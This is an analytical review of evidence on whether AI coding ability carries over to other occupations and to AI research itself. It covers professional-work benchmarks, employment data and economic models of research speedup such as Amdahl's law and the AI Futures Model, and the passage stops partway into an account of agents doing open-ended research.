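Tests of professional work should show more directly whether models that are good at coding are also good at other jobs. The two best-known tests give very different results. One, OpenAI's GDPval, covers 44 occupations from the industries that contribute most to US economic output, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the number of tasks at 1,320. Human experts compare the model's document with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's to be at least as good.

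The Remote Labor Index, by CAIS and Scale AI, tests AI on projects that clients commissioned on the freelancing site Upwork. Most require images, video, audio or other media rather than text. According to Epoch AI's Burnham, graders see the client's instructions, the freelancer's accepted work and the AI's attempt, and judge whether the client would probably have accepted the attempt too.

The best GDPval score has risen from 47.6% to more than 85%. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably. On the podcast in 2026, Burnham said that GDPval was close to saturated and that the Remote Labor Index was "definitely not". He described obvious failures, such as an agent that was asked to draw the Superman logo in a drawing program and submitted an unrecognizable blob.

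Both results can be right, because the gap between the scores reflects the kind of output and the standard of success as well as the difficulty of the work. An architect might have to write a two-page comparison of two floor plans, with both plans attached, or produce a three-dimensional model of the building with rendered views of each room. A grader may still prefer the AI's comparison if one paragraph is weak, but a client will reject the design if the staircase ends at a wall. The second job also depends on seeing whether the result looks right, and vision was one of the relative weaknesses of the Claude models that excelled at agentic work.

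Florian Brand, who worked on Epoch AI's review of these benchmarks, compares GDPval's tasks to fixing a bug or adding a small feature in software. If that comparison holds, a model that does well on GDPval can change how an analyst spends the day, as coding agents have for programmers, without replacing the analyst. Burnham says this matches his experience of having models write reports that would take him less than a day.

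Another benchmark in the same review, APEX-Agents, is designed to make professional work as easy to score as code. It covers corporate law, consulting and investment banking, and an AI grader scores the answers using a detailed rubric. An answer about a data breach might lose a point for failing to say whether a particular contract clause had been violated. A rubric works for questions whose answers are in the documents, but one for advice on whether to sue would be much harder to write.

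### Learning an unfamiliar environment

GDPval's tasks resemble documents that models have seen in huge numbers. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing the flexibility people associate with general intelligence. It puts a model in small, game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026.

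*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, reports two scores for the model. It reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context window. The first score is better for comparing models from different companies. The 37-point difference shows how much a model's apparent ability to learn can depend on help with its memory, for which coding agents already use workarounds. Even the lower score is a very large gain in six months on tasks that look nothing like fixing bugs. This is evidence against the idea that models have improved only at coding, though it doesn't show whether training on code helped.

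## Has automation spread from software to other occupations?

People in most office occupations now use AI, but no available data show another occupation handing over as much of its work to AI as programmers have. Matt Shumer claims that other occupations will follow software engineering. His essay had 65 million views two days after he posted it, according to *“Something Big Is Happening” Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*.

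### Shumer's argument and the reply

Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, describes asking for an app, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to finished work. He expects people in law, finance, medicine, accounting, customer service and several other fields to have the same experience soon, and reports that the people building AI say it will take one to five years. He argues that workers displaced by earlier waves of automation could move to work that machines could not do. For example, a factory worker could retrain for an office job. He thinks workers displaced by AI will not have this option because AI is improving at all cognitive work at once.

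The claim is stronger if it doesn't depend on coding skill transferring to other work. If software is ahead mostly because AI companies focused on it first, automation should spread to other occupations as those companies shift their effort to them.

Shumer's own evidence is thin. Apart from his experience as a programmer, he mainly cites the managing partner of a large law firm, who told him that AI gets significantly better at his work every couple of months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, complains that Shumer gives no data on reliability (*About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*).

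Vredenburgh and Wong agree that AI is disrupting coders' work. They say that extending this forecast to all jobs requires evidence of how AI affects work in particular occupations, and an economic model that turns those effects into a prediction for the whole economy. Predictions like Shumer's usually include neither, so critics have no model to dispute. Their warning about virtual reality draws partly on inside knowledge, since Wong works on selling Meta's headsets to companies. Customers hesitated because the returns were unproven and employers did too little to help staff accept an unfamiliar technology.

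The comparison with virtual reality is weak in one respect. Few office workers chose to use a headset, whereas more than 40% of employed Americans already use generative AI at work, according to a household survey cited in *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. But the two authors' main objection still holds, because using AI for part of a job is far from automating it.

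### The share of AI use that goes to programming

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports that sort samples of Claude sessions by occupational task. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) attributes roughly 30% of sessions to computer and mathematical work, although these occupations make up 4% of US employment. Management accounts for 4% of sessions and 7% of employment. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the index probably overstates programming's share of AI use in general.

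That share has not fallen much. It was more than a third in 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, and 35% in February 2026, according to The Decoder. The slightly lower figure in June may reflect changes in how Anthropic samples sessions. Business and financial tasks fell from 6% to 3% of use between January and August 2025, and management tasks from 5% to 3%. People could still have used Claude just as much for these tasks, because total use may have grown. If it doubled over those months, for example, a drop from 6% to 3% would leave the amount of business and financial use unchanged.

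The growing variety of tasks in Claude's chat product is weak evidence that AI is spreading to other occupations. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of chat traffic in late 2025 and 19% three months later, but some programming moved elsewhere. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in the chat product and rose by 14% in the interface that software developers use to connect their own programs to Claude, PPC Land reports. Personal use also grew from 35% to 42% of chat traffic. Anthropic (2026) attributes the greater variety to questions about sports, shopping and home maintenance, and says that early adopters typically favor coding while later ones bring a wider range of tasks.

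Anthropic found in 2025 that coding makes up a larger share of Claude use in countries where few people use it, while people in countries with heavy use also apply it to education, science and other subjects. So AI use seems to start with programmers and then broaden, as Shumer would expect. The data can't show whether later users delegate as much of their work as programmers do.

### Adoption by firms

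About 20% of US businesses say they use AI, according to a nationally representative Census Bureau survey. Other surveys give much higher figures. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, finds that more than half of its clients pay for AI, but unusually many of its clients are technology firms. The Census figure also gives a bakery with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000, and large firms adopt AI more often. SIEPR notes that the surveys' results are much closer when researchers weight firms by number of employees.

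Most adopters use AI in only one or two parts of the business, or only occasionally across more of them. SIEPR cites a McKinsey survey in which most businesses were still experimenting with AI or running pilot projects, and only a few large companies had gone further. The most common uses are in sales and marketing, information technology, strategy, finance and accounting, so adoption has moved beyond software. But only 5% of firms in the Census survey report any effect on employment, and they are evenly split between gains and losses. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity.

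AI can be widely used at work while automating little of it. Suppose everyone at a firm spends two hours of a 40-hour week on email, and AI halves that. Every employee now uses AI, but it saves only 2.5% of their working time. Anthropic's June report gives a real example. Managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 Claude users who answered its survey, but only 4% of Claude sessions involve management tasks. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for other things, and many respondents said AI lacks abilities such as judgment and managing people.

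### Employment of young workers

If AI were replacing office workers, employers might stop hiring beginners before they dismissed anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, look for this in records from the payroll company ADP. They follow a fixed set of firms, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly do.

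They find no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as their peers'. The gap comes from less hiring, not more departures, and older workers show no comparable gap.

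Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated the analysis without computer occupations, and the result for young workers hardly changed. The remaining exposed workers include bank tellers, bookkeepers and receptionists. Whatever is holding back the hiring of young people is therefore not confined to software, which supports Shumer's view. But if software had been affected first and other occupations were only starting to follow, as he suggests, excluding computer occupations should have noticeably weakened the result. It looks more like a slowdown that affected many office occupations at about the same time.

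AI may not be the main cause of the decline. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points, when the researchers adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. That adjustment is hard to interpret. Graduates may have suffered from something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were losing ground before ChatGPT was released. But they were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the end of the boom can't explain the decline since then.

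Other data show a smaller effect. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. The pattern is therefore probably real for office work, though its cause is uncertain.

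That cause could be remote work, which makes it harder for beginners to learn from colleagues. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and hiring was much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to the payroll data and still found the link. Another possible cause is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations started to decline after the rate increases began but before ChatGPT came out.

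The best evidence that AI is involved is that job losses depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work alongside it. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing off tasks was associated with about 10% lower employment among the youngest workers. Working alongside Claude showed no such relationship, and interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

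Several findings in SIEPR's review suggest that automation has not spread to other occupations. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. A large Danish study from 2025 found that AI had changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings, though the study is too early to reflect today's agents. Even in software, job postings for developers grew faster than postings for other occupations in the year to July 2026. Cheaper programming may lead companies to order more software, so the occupation could grow even as much of its work is automated.

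### Obstacles other than ability

An occupation can also stay unchanged because employers can't easily use an AI that is already good enough. Suppose a regional bank wants an agent to decide on loans to small businesses. Even if the agent were better at this than any loan officer, the bank would face several obstacles. The customers' records sit in a forty-year-old system that only a few employees know how to search, and the bank doesn't want to send them to an outside AI company. If the agent turns someone down, US law requires the bank to give specific reasons. If it approves too many bad loans, the bank loses the money. Even after solving these problems, the bank would save little until it reorganized its loan officers' work.

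Automation is much easier for a software company because its code is already in files that an agent can read, and its engineers can try a change on a copy and usually undo a mistake.

Shumer agrees that licensing, legal responsibility and regulation will delay adoption, but says they won't prevent it. The history of computers suggests that the delay could be long. According to SIEPR, firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s, largely because firms first had to buy other software, retrain staff and reorganize.

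These obstacles make slow adoption poor evidence that AI lacks ability. They also make Shumer's claim hard to test, since anyone can blame regulation when an occupation fails to follow software. It helps to look at an employer with few of these obstacles.

### Automation inside Anthropic

Anthropic is about as favorable a place for AI as exists, because it is a young organization with the newest models and staff who want to use them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) examine the company's own records in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. The table shows growth in output per person between December 2025 and May 2026, as reported in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

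| Staff | Measure of output | May 2026 level as a multiple of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Code changes saved | 5.1 |
| Scientists | Data queries | 3.1 |
| Legal staff | Contracts processed | 3.1 |
| Salespeople | Deals closed | 1.7 |
| Recruiters | People hired | 1.4 |
| Accounts payable staff | Invoices processed | 1.4 |

Every kind of work sped up, but engineering sped up most. None of these counts measures the value of the work, and some depend on more than AI, such as demand for the product in sales and the number of vacancies in recruiting. Still, the legal figure is strikingly high for work without automatic tests. The invoice figure is surprisingly low, since many people would expect AI to take over such routine office work early.

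Part of the change outside engineering is programming done in other departments. One sales representative spent three or four hours building a personal dashboard with AI. Coding sessions among non-technical staff rose 45-fold between August 2025 and May 2026. AI now writes code for these employees, but much of their original job remains.

The effect on hiring is clearest in technical work, where junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of new hires. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Technical staff still grew, though more slowly than sales, finance and recruiting staff. Administrative departments hired few additional people as the company expanded, which is closer to what Shumer predicts.

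People remain the constraint even here. By August 2026, employees' agents were working about six times as many hours as the employees. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% in fall 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published the study, and has an interest in showing that its product works well outside engineering.

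### What would confirm or refute the claim

Employment figures can miss automation, so tracking how much of their work people delegate would be more informative. Programmers first accepted AI suggestions, then handed over whole tasks and checked the results, and at some companies they now supervise several agents at once. The case for coding as a proxy would be much stronger if accountants, for example, went through the same stages two or three years later, with AI closing a client's monthly books and the accountant correcting only a few entries. Fewer junior hires per client would be further evidence, especially if the decline appeared first at the firms that delegate most.

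The claim would be weakened if other occupations stopped at the first stage even where the obstacles are low. New accounting firms with modern systems and permission to use AI freely would be a good test. If they needed about as many people per client as old firms did, regulation and outdated computers could no longer plausibly explain the lack of change. A simultaneous decline across office work would also count against the idea that automation spreads in sequence, since software would then give no advance warning. Shumer's forecast of one to five years runs until early 2031, so slow progress in 2026 does not yet refute it.

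## How much would automating coding speed up AI research?

Suppose AI researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes that part of the job instant. They still need the other 60% of their time for everything else, so research runs at most 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. In general, if coding takes a share p of research time and becomes s times as fast, research becomes

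1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. When p is 0.4, coding ten times as fast makes research 1.56 times as fast, so most of the possible gain arrives long before coding becomes instant.

The 40% is only an assumption. Anthropic has sorted its work on new models into 378 task categories and weighted each by staff time, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the company has published only totals. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much staff time goes to coding.

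Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers keep working in the same way, which they might not do if coding took almost no time. For example, a researcher's 50-hour week might consist of 20 hours of coding, 15 hours of running and watching experiments, and 15 hours of planning and interpreting them. Instant coding would let her do the same research in 30 hours. If she also had AI write programs that stop failing experiments early and chart the results, she might save another 10 hours and work 2.5 times as fast as before.

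Karthik Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability* gives a sense of how much reorganizing could matter. If AI can do a share *a* of research tasks, and AI labor on those tasks is unlimited, research runs at most (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times as fast. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can make up for less of one kind of work with more of another. When σ is 0, they can't, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. With 40% of tasks automated, the maximum speedup is 1.67 times at σ = 0, about 3.7 times at the paper's baseline of 0.61, and about 20 times at 0.83, the top of its range. The baseline comes from an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy, and nobody has measured σ for the tasks inside an AI company.

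Neither formula accounts for the computing power that experiments need. If a company's chips are already fully used, writing code faster may only add to the experiments waiting to run.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, treats both labor and computing power as limits on AI research. Its developer, the AI Futures Project, is a forecasting organization best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superhuman.

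An important milestone in the model is the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model's terms, the AI uses 5% of the company's computing power and gets as much coding done alone as the human programmers would without AI. That is far from unlimited coding labor. If the AI and the programmers did the same kinds of work and their output added up, the company would have only twice as much coding labor as the programmers provide without AI. It would have more if each specialized.

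The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research without human researchers. To reach it, an AI also needs research taste as good as the best human researcher's. Research taste is skill at choosing research questions and experiments and at judging what the results mean.

To calculate how fast research moves, the model starts with coding labor, which it divides into many tasks. AI contributes nothing to a task until it is capable enough to do it, and then becomes steadily more efficient. The tasks substitute poorly for one another, since a team can't make up for a serious bug by writing more features. With the model's default setting, if AI could do half of the tasks without human labor and the programmers moved to the other half, the company would have the equivalent of about 2.8 times as much coding labor.

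Adding coding labor brings diminishing returns. A hundred programmers can't write an experiment's code a hundred times as fast as one, because they have to divide up the work and wait for one another. The model therefore raises coding labor to a power of about 0.5, roughly its square root, so a hundred times as much labor has about ten times the effect.

The model then combines coding labor with experimental compute, the computing power a company spends on trial runs and tests. The result is experiment throughput, or how fast the company gets experiments done. It uses a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, a standard formula in economics for inputs that can partly replace each other:

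X = (α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- X is experiment throughput.
- N is effective coding labor. It equals L^λ, where L is the total coding labor of people and AI, and λ is about 0.5.
- K is effective experimental compute. It equals C^ζ, where C is the amount of experimental compute and ζ is about 0.65, so twice as much compute has about 1.6 times the effect.
- α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
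- ρ is the substitution parameter. At 1, labor and compute can replace each other completely. The further it falls below zero, the more the scarcer of the two limits throughput.

Research taste multiplies the result:

R = T·X

R is research effort, and T is the average research taste of everyone choosing experiments. A typical researcher at the company has a taste of 1, and the best in a thousand has a taste of 3.7. When AI develops better taste than some of the researchers, its taste replaces theirs in the average. If a company's researchers all had a taste of 1 and an AI with a taste of 3.7 replaced them, the company would learn 3.7 times as much from the same number of experiments. Because taste multiplies throughput, better taste can keep speeding up research after a shortage of compute has made extra coding labor nearly useless.

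Research effort, R, then raises software efficiency, S, the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of a company's training compute. S grows at a rate of S^(1−β)·R, where β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Whether AI research could keep accelerating itself depends partly on β.

To see what coding alone contributes, suppose that labor and compute have equal weights (α = 0.5), that compute stays fixed (K = 1), and that coding labor rises tenfold. Effective coding labor is then the square root of 10, or 3.16. At the model's median ρ of −0.155, throughput is

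(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.16^(−0.155))^(−1/0.155) ≈ 1.7

times its old level. If ρ is −1, it is about 1.5 times its old level. The equal weights are a simplification, but the example shows how much of a large gain in coding can disappear before it reaches research. Even if Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer were a true eightfold rise in coding labor, which the company says it is not, throughput would rise only about 1.5 to 1.6 times.

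The effect on AI progress as a whole is smaller still, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the part of *AI 2027* that predicts when AI will automate coding, assume that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. If that is still true, research that runs 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast makes AI progress only about 1.25 to 1.35 times as fast, at least at first. They also guess that if AI made researchers 50% more productive, algorithms might improve only 15% faster because computing power is limited.

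### Why the substitution parameter matters so much

The table repeats the example for larger increases in coding labor and other values of ρ. Each entry is the new throughput as a multiple of the old.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ) | 10 times the coding labor | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.6 | No ceiling |
| −0.155 | 0.87 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 87 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4 |
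| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

The value of ρ hardly matters with ten times the coding labor, but with unlimited labor, research could run twice as fast or 87 times as fast depending on ρ. This makes it hard to estimate ρ from AI companies' experience today. A company whose research had sped up 1.6 times could not tell from that figure alone whether it was close to its maximum speedup or far below it.

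The ceiling of 87 is also less dramatic than it looks, because getting near it would take an enormous amount of coding labor. At a ρ of −0.155, even a tenfold increase in throughput would take about 140,000 times as much coding labor. The AI Futures Project is also unsure of the ceiling, and its 90% range for how many times faster research would run with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201.

All these figures are for a fixed amount of experimental compute. But companies keep buying chips and can also move some from serving customers to research. Both raise the ceiling. At a ρ of −1, doubling experimental compute would raise it from 2 to about 3.1.

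In practice, ρ depends on how well careful work can replace computing power. A team might have enough chips for ten large experiments a month but lose three to bugs. Better programmers, or AI, could find the bugs beforehand with small tests, and the team would get ten useful results instead of seven without any new chips. But once all ten experiments work, more debugging can't produce an eleventh. To learn even faster, the team has to design experiments that reveal more or need less computing power.

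Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which reports interviews with AI researchers, lists better experimental design, fewer subtle bugs and faster analysis as ways AI could make research more efficient. It also lists possible limits, which are the compute and time that large experiments need and the difficulty of collecting real-world data. The interviews did not settle whether many small experiments could replace a large one, since some algorithms work well at one scale but not at another.

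Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, is more optimistic. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he argues that labor can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest. He thinks there is a good chance that a shortage of compute wouldn't slow AI research much until very late in the process of self-improvement.

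One reason to doubt the lowest ceilings is that they imply extra labor stops helping close to today's level, which would be quite a coincidence. Suppose a company kept all its chips but had one ten-thousandth of its present coding labor. At a ρ of −1, its throughput would fall to about 2% of today's. Going from that tiny staff to today's would therefore multiply output by 50, yet adding an unlimited number of programmers to today's staff could only double it. The coincidence is less unlikely than it first seems, though, because companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, and they have reason to stop hiring when new staff would mostly wait for chips.

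The formula may also be wrong for amounts of labor that no company has ever had. With vast amounts of cheap labor, companies could switch to research that needs less compute. Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, says it leaves this out, and he considers this a reason to expect faster progress after coding is automated.

### Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure it

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

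When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants to keep its costs down should use more compute per employee. How strongly it responds depends on how easily compute can replace labor. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. (K here is the plain amount of research compute, without the diminishing returns in the AI Futures Model.)

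They found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that doubling wages relative to the price of compute would lead a company to use about six times as much compute per employee. Labor and compute would be such good substitutes that there would be no limit to what extra labor could achieve.

That calculation assumes that a given amount of computing power was equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But if researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, each experiment becomes more expensive as those models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Although compute had become cheaper, the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean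 that extra labor was useless without more experiments.

In the AI Futures Model, the first estimate corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and the second to a ρ far below −1. The two estimates therefore cover the full range of the dispute, from the view that automating coding could speed up AI research without limit to the view that it wouldn't speed it up at all.

Neither version is clearly better. The second seems more realistic for ideas that work only at large scale. Also, if the first version had been right, adding the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, but it changed the result completely. However, the second version depends more heavily on the weakest data. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge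 that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though the second version is supposed to measure that number. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the second version's close fit is weak evidence in its favor.

The other data have problems too. The employee counts include people in operations and product teams, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The results held up in most of the paper's checks, including one that used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively unchanged, but an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on what labor can achieve, and the 2.58 estimate implied no ceiling. The 0.89 estimate corresponds to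 a ρ of about −0.12, close to the AI Futures Model's median.

Even a precise estimate from these data would not settle how much automating coding would speed up AI research. The study measures all labor at AI companies, and coding is only part of that labor. It also covers years in which people did nearly all the work, so it can't show what would happen with a thousand times as much labor.

### The dispute over AI 2027

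*AI 2027* estimates that a superhuman coder would make AI research 5 times as fast, a superhuman AI researcher 25 times as fast, and two later milestones 250 and 2,000 times as fast. The best-known objection based on Amdahl's law comes from Steve Newman, the programmer who argued that large projects differ from bundles of small tasks. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, published that April, he considered these figures the scenario's weak point.

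Newman asks readers to imagine that AI research consists of 200 activities. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but hardly helps with the last 10. If those 10 make up only 1% of the work, research can't run more than 100 times as fast. He admits that this is too simple, because an AI that chose experiments superbly could partly make up for being slow at other things. But he thinks a complex process tends to move at the speed of its slowest steps.

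Ryan Greenblatt replied that each milestone already covers the weakest skill that matters. A system that excels at 190 activities but slows research down because of the other 10 is not a superhuman AI researcher, however well it codes. The scenario allows a superhuman AI researcher to be slightly worse than people at only a few activities, because it has to do the best researcher's whole job 30 times as fast. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the scenario's authors said that the analysis already took Newman's bottlenecks into account, though he said that he and his coauthors were very uncertain and that he wanted more research.

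The reply answers the objection that the large increases are impossible, but it makes the milestones harder to reach. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at every activity that could delay research, the date it arrives depends on the activity AI masters last. Coding is a poor guide to that date because AI has mastered it early.

Newman accepts part of this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, where he says he had misunderstood what "superhuman AI researcher" meant. He still finds the largest increases hard to believe, but says his intuition may be wrong.

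The fivefold increase from a superhuman coder matters most for judging coding as a proxy. If only coding sped up, then by Amdahl's law coding would have to take at least 80% of research time for research to run five times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder by its ability to implement experiments, not to choose or prioritize them. But they expect the first one to have at least the research taste of a typical researcher at a leading AI company, so the fivefold estimate doesn't depend on coding alone.

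Their definition also requires that the company be able to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. In the equal-weights example, suppose that the square root applies only to the number of agents, since a faster agent doesn't have to coordinate with more colleagues. Effective coding labor is then 30 × √30, or about 164 times its old level. Throughput would rise about eightfold at a ρ of −0.155 and about twofold at −1. A fivefold increase is therefore possible, but only if labor can replace compute fairly well.

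The project's own later work gives Newman some support. The AI Futures Project reports that its December 2025 model predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier model did, in significant part because it expects AI to speed up research less before that point. The earlier model had not treated experimental compute as a separate input. (The project has since revised its dates again.)

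Newman also asked how much of the work of building better models resembles what someone with a doctorate in machine learning does. Companies also have to collect data and test models for safety. Greenblatt thinks expertise outside machine learning and software hardly ever matters, except perhaps for getting data from people. He points out that researchers can improve a model's fiction without being great novelists. If he is right, an AI doesn't need to master every profession before it can automate AI research, though it still needs to do more than write code.

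### How much of AI research is easy to check

Coding agents do best when testing their results as they work takes few resources, especially on tasks that need few new ideas. In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that little of today's AI research fits this description. Most experiments at AI companies take a lot of resources to check or need judgment to design and interpret. Building infrastructure and making programs more efficient come closer but often don't fit completely.

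One task that does fit is writing a fast version of a new model design from a precise specification. An AI can check the fast version by comparing its results at small scale with those of a slow version known to be correct. If this took little human effort, researchers could try complicated designs that now take too much engineering, and a company could more easily use several kinds of chips together. Greenblatt also gives the examples of building well-specified internal tools and experimenting with prompts when a cheap, reliable benchmark exists. He thinks some very small training experiments might be valuable too, but finding ones worth running may take good ideas.

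Speedups to a full-scale training run look similar but are much harder to check. Some problems appear only when thousands of chips work together, and a test at that scale is expensive. Some changes also affect what the model learns. For example, engineers can save time by letting parts of the system get further out of sync. The program may then run faster but produce a worse model, which nobody discovers until much later.

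Greenblatt is unsure how to classify reinforcement learning environments and the collection and processing of data. An AI can write an environment and confirm that it runs, but confirming that it rewards the right behavior is harder. This matters less if a model can still learn well when a fair share of its environments are faulty, because AI could then produce them in bulk without checking each one closely.

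He concludes that even very strong performance on easily checked tasks would speed up research only moderately before something else became the limit. He admits that he isn't confident about how much of AI research these tasks make up, and that companies may find ways to turn more of their research into such tasks.

Extreme performance could make a bigger difference. Greenblatt imagines an AI that does easily checked tasks a trillion times as cheaply and quickly as people but is no better than today's models at anything else. He thinks this would speed up AI research massively, probably through methods very different from today's, such as running enormous numbers of tiny experiments. In the equal-weights example, a trillion times the coding labor would multiply throughput by about 43 at a ρ of −0.155, but still only double it at −1. If tiny experiments could replace large ones as Greenblatt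 imagines, that twofold ceiling would be wrong.

Computing power is scarce, which is why the need for checks that use little of it matters so much. An AI that learned more from each compute-heavy experiment than top researchers do could speed up research massively, even if it had no other advantage. But that would take research taste as good as theirs, which Greenblatt expected to be at least several years away if progress continued at the pace of early 2026.

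A much less capable AI might still help a lot. Greenblatt thinks much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. AIs that were very fast engineers with mediocre taste could therefore speed it up considerably, as long as people supplied the ideas and some of the judgment. In small safety projects, he has found that he can often make up for a model's poor judgment by having it do the work far more thoroughly, even though much of the extra work has little value. This is practical when experiments need little computing power, but on a large training experiment it would use up computing power that other researchers need.

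Models also have to learn how much computing power to use on a question. Greenblatt found Claude Opus 4.5 a bit too reluctant to use resources and Opus 4.6 a bit too willing. Small faults like these may be easy to correct, but reinforcement learning requires many attempts at each task, and companies generally can't afford to repeat their most expensive experiments that often. But he thinks what models learn from cheaper experiments might carry over easily to expensive ones.

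## How much of the rest of AI research can models do?

Suppose some researchers notice that their model forgets instructions from early in a long conversation. They choose a question, perhaps whether training on longer conversations would help. They design an experiment that trains one copy of the model on long conversations and another on the same amount of shorter text. They implement it by writing the code and preparing the data, then run it and watch for crashes. If the first copy forgets less, they have to interpret the result, because the improvement may have come from cleaner training text rather than longer conversations. Then they decide what to do next, which might be a larger experiment, a fairer one or a different question.

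Coding skill matters most for implementing an experiment and somewhat for running it. The other steps in research depend more on research taste, which the AI Futures Model treats separately from coding labor. Most benchmarks provide little evidence about those steps because they mainly test software engineering, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Implementing and running experiments

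In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it started with. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions.

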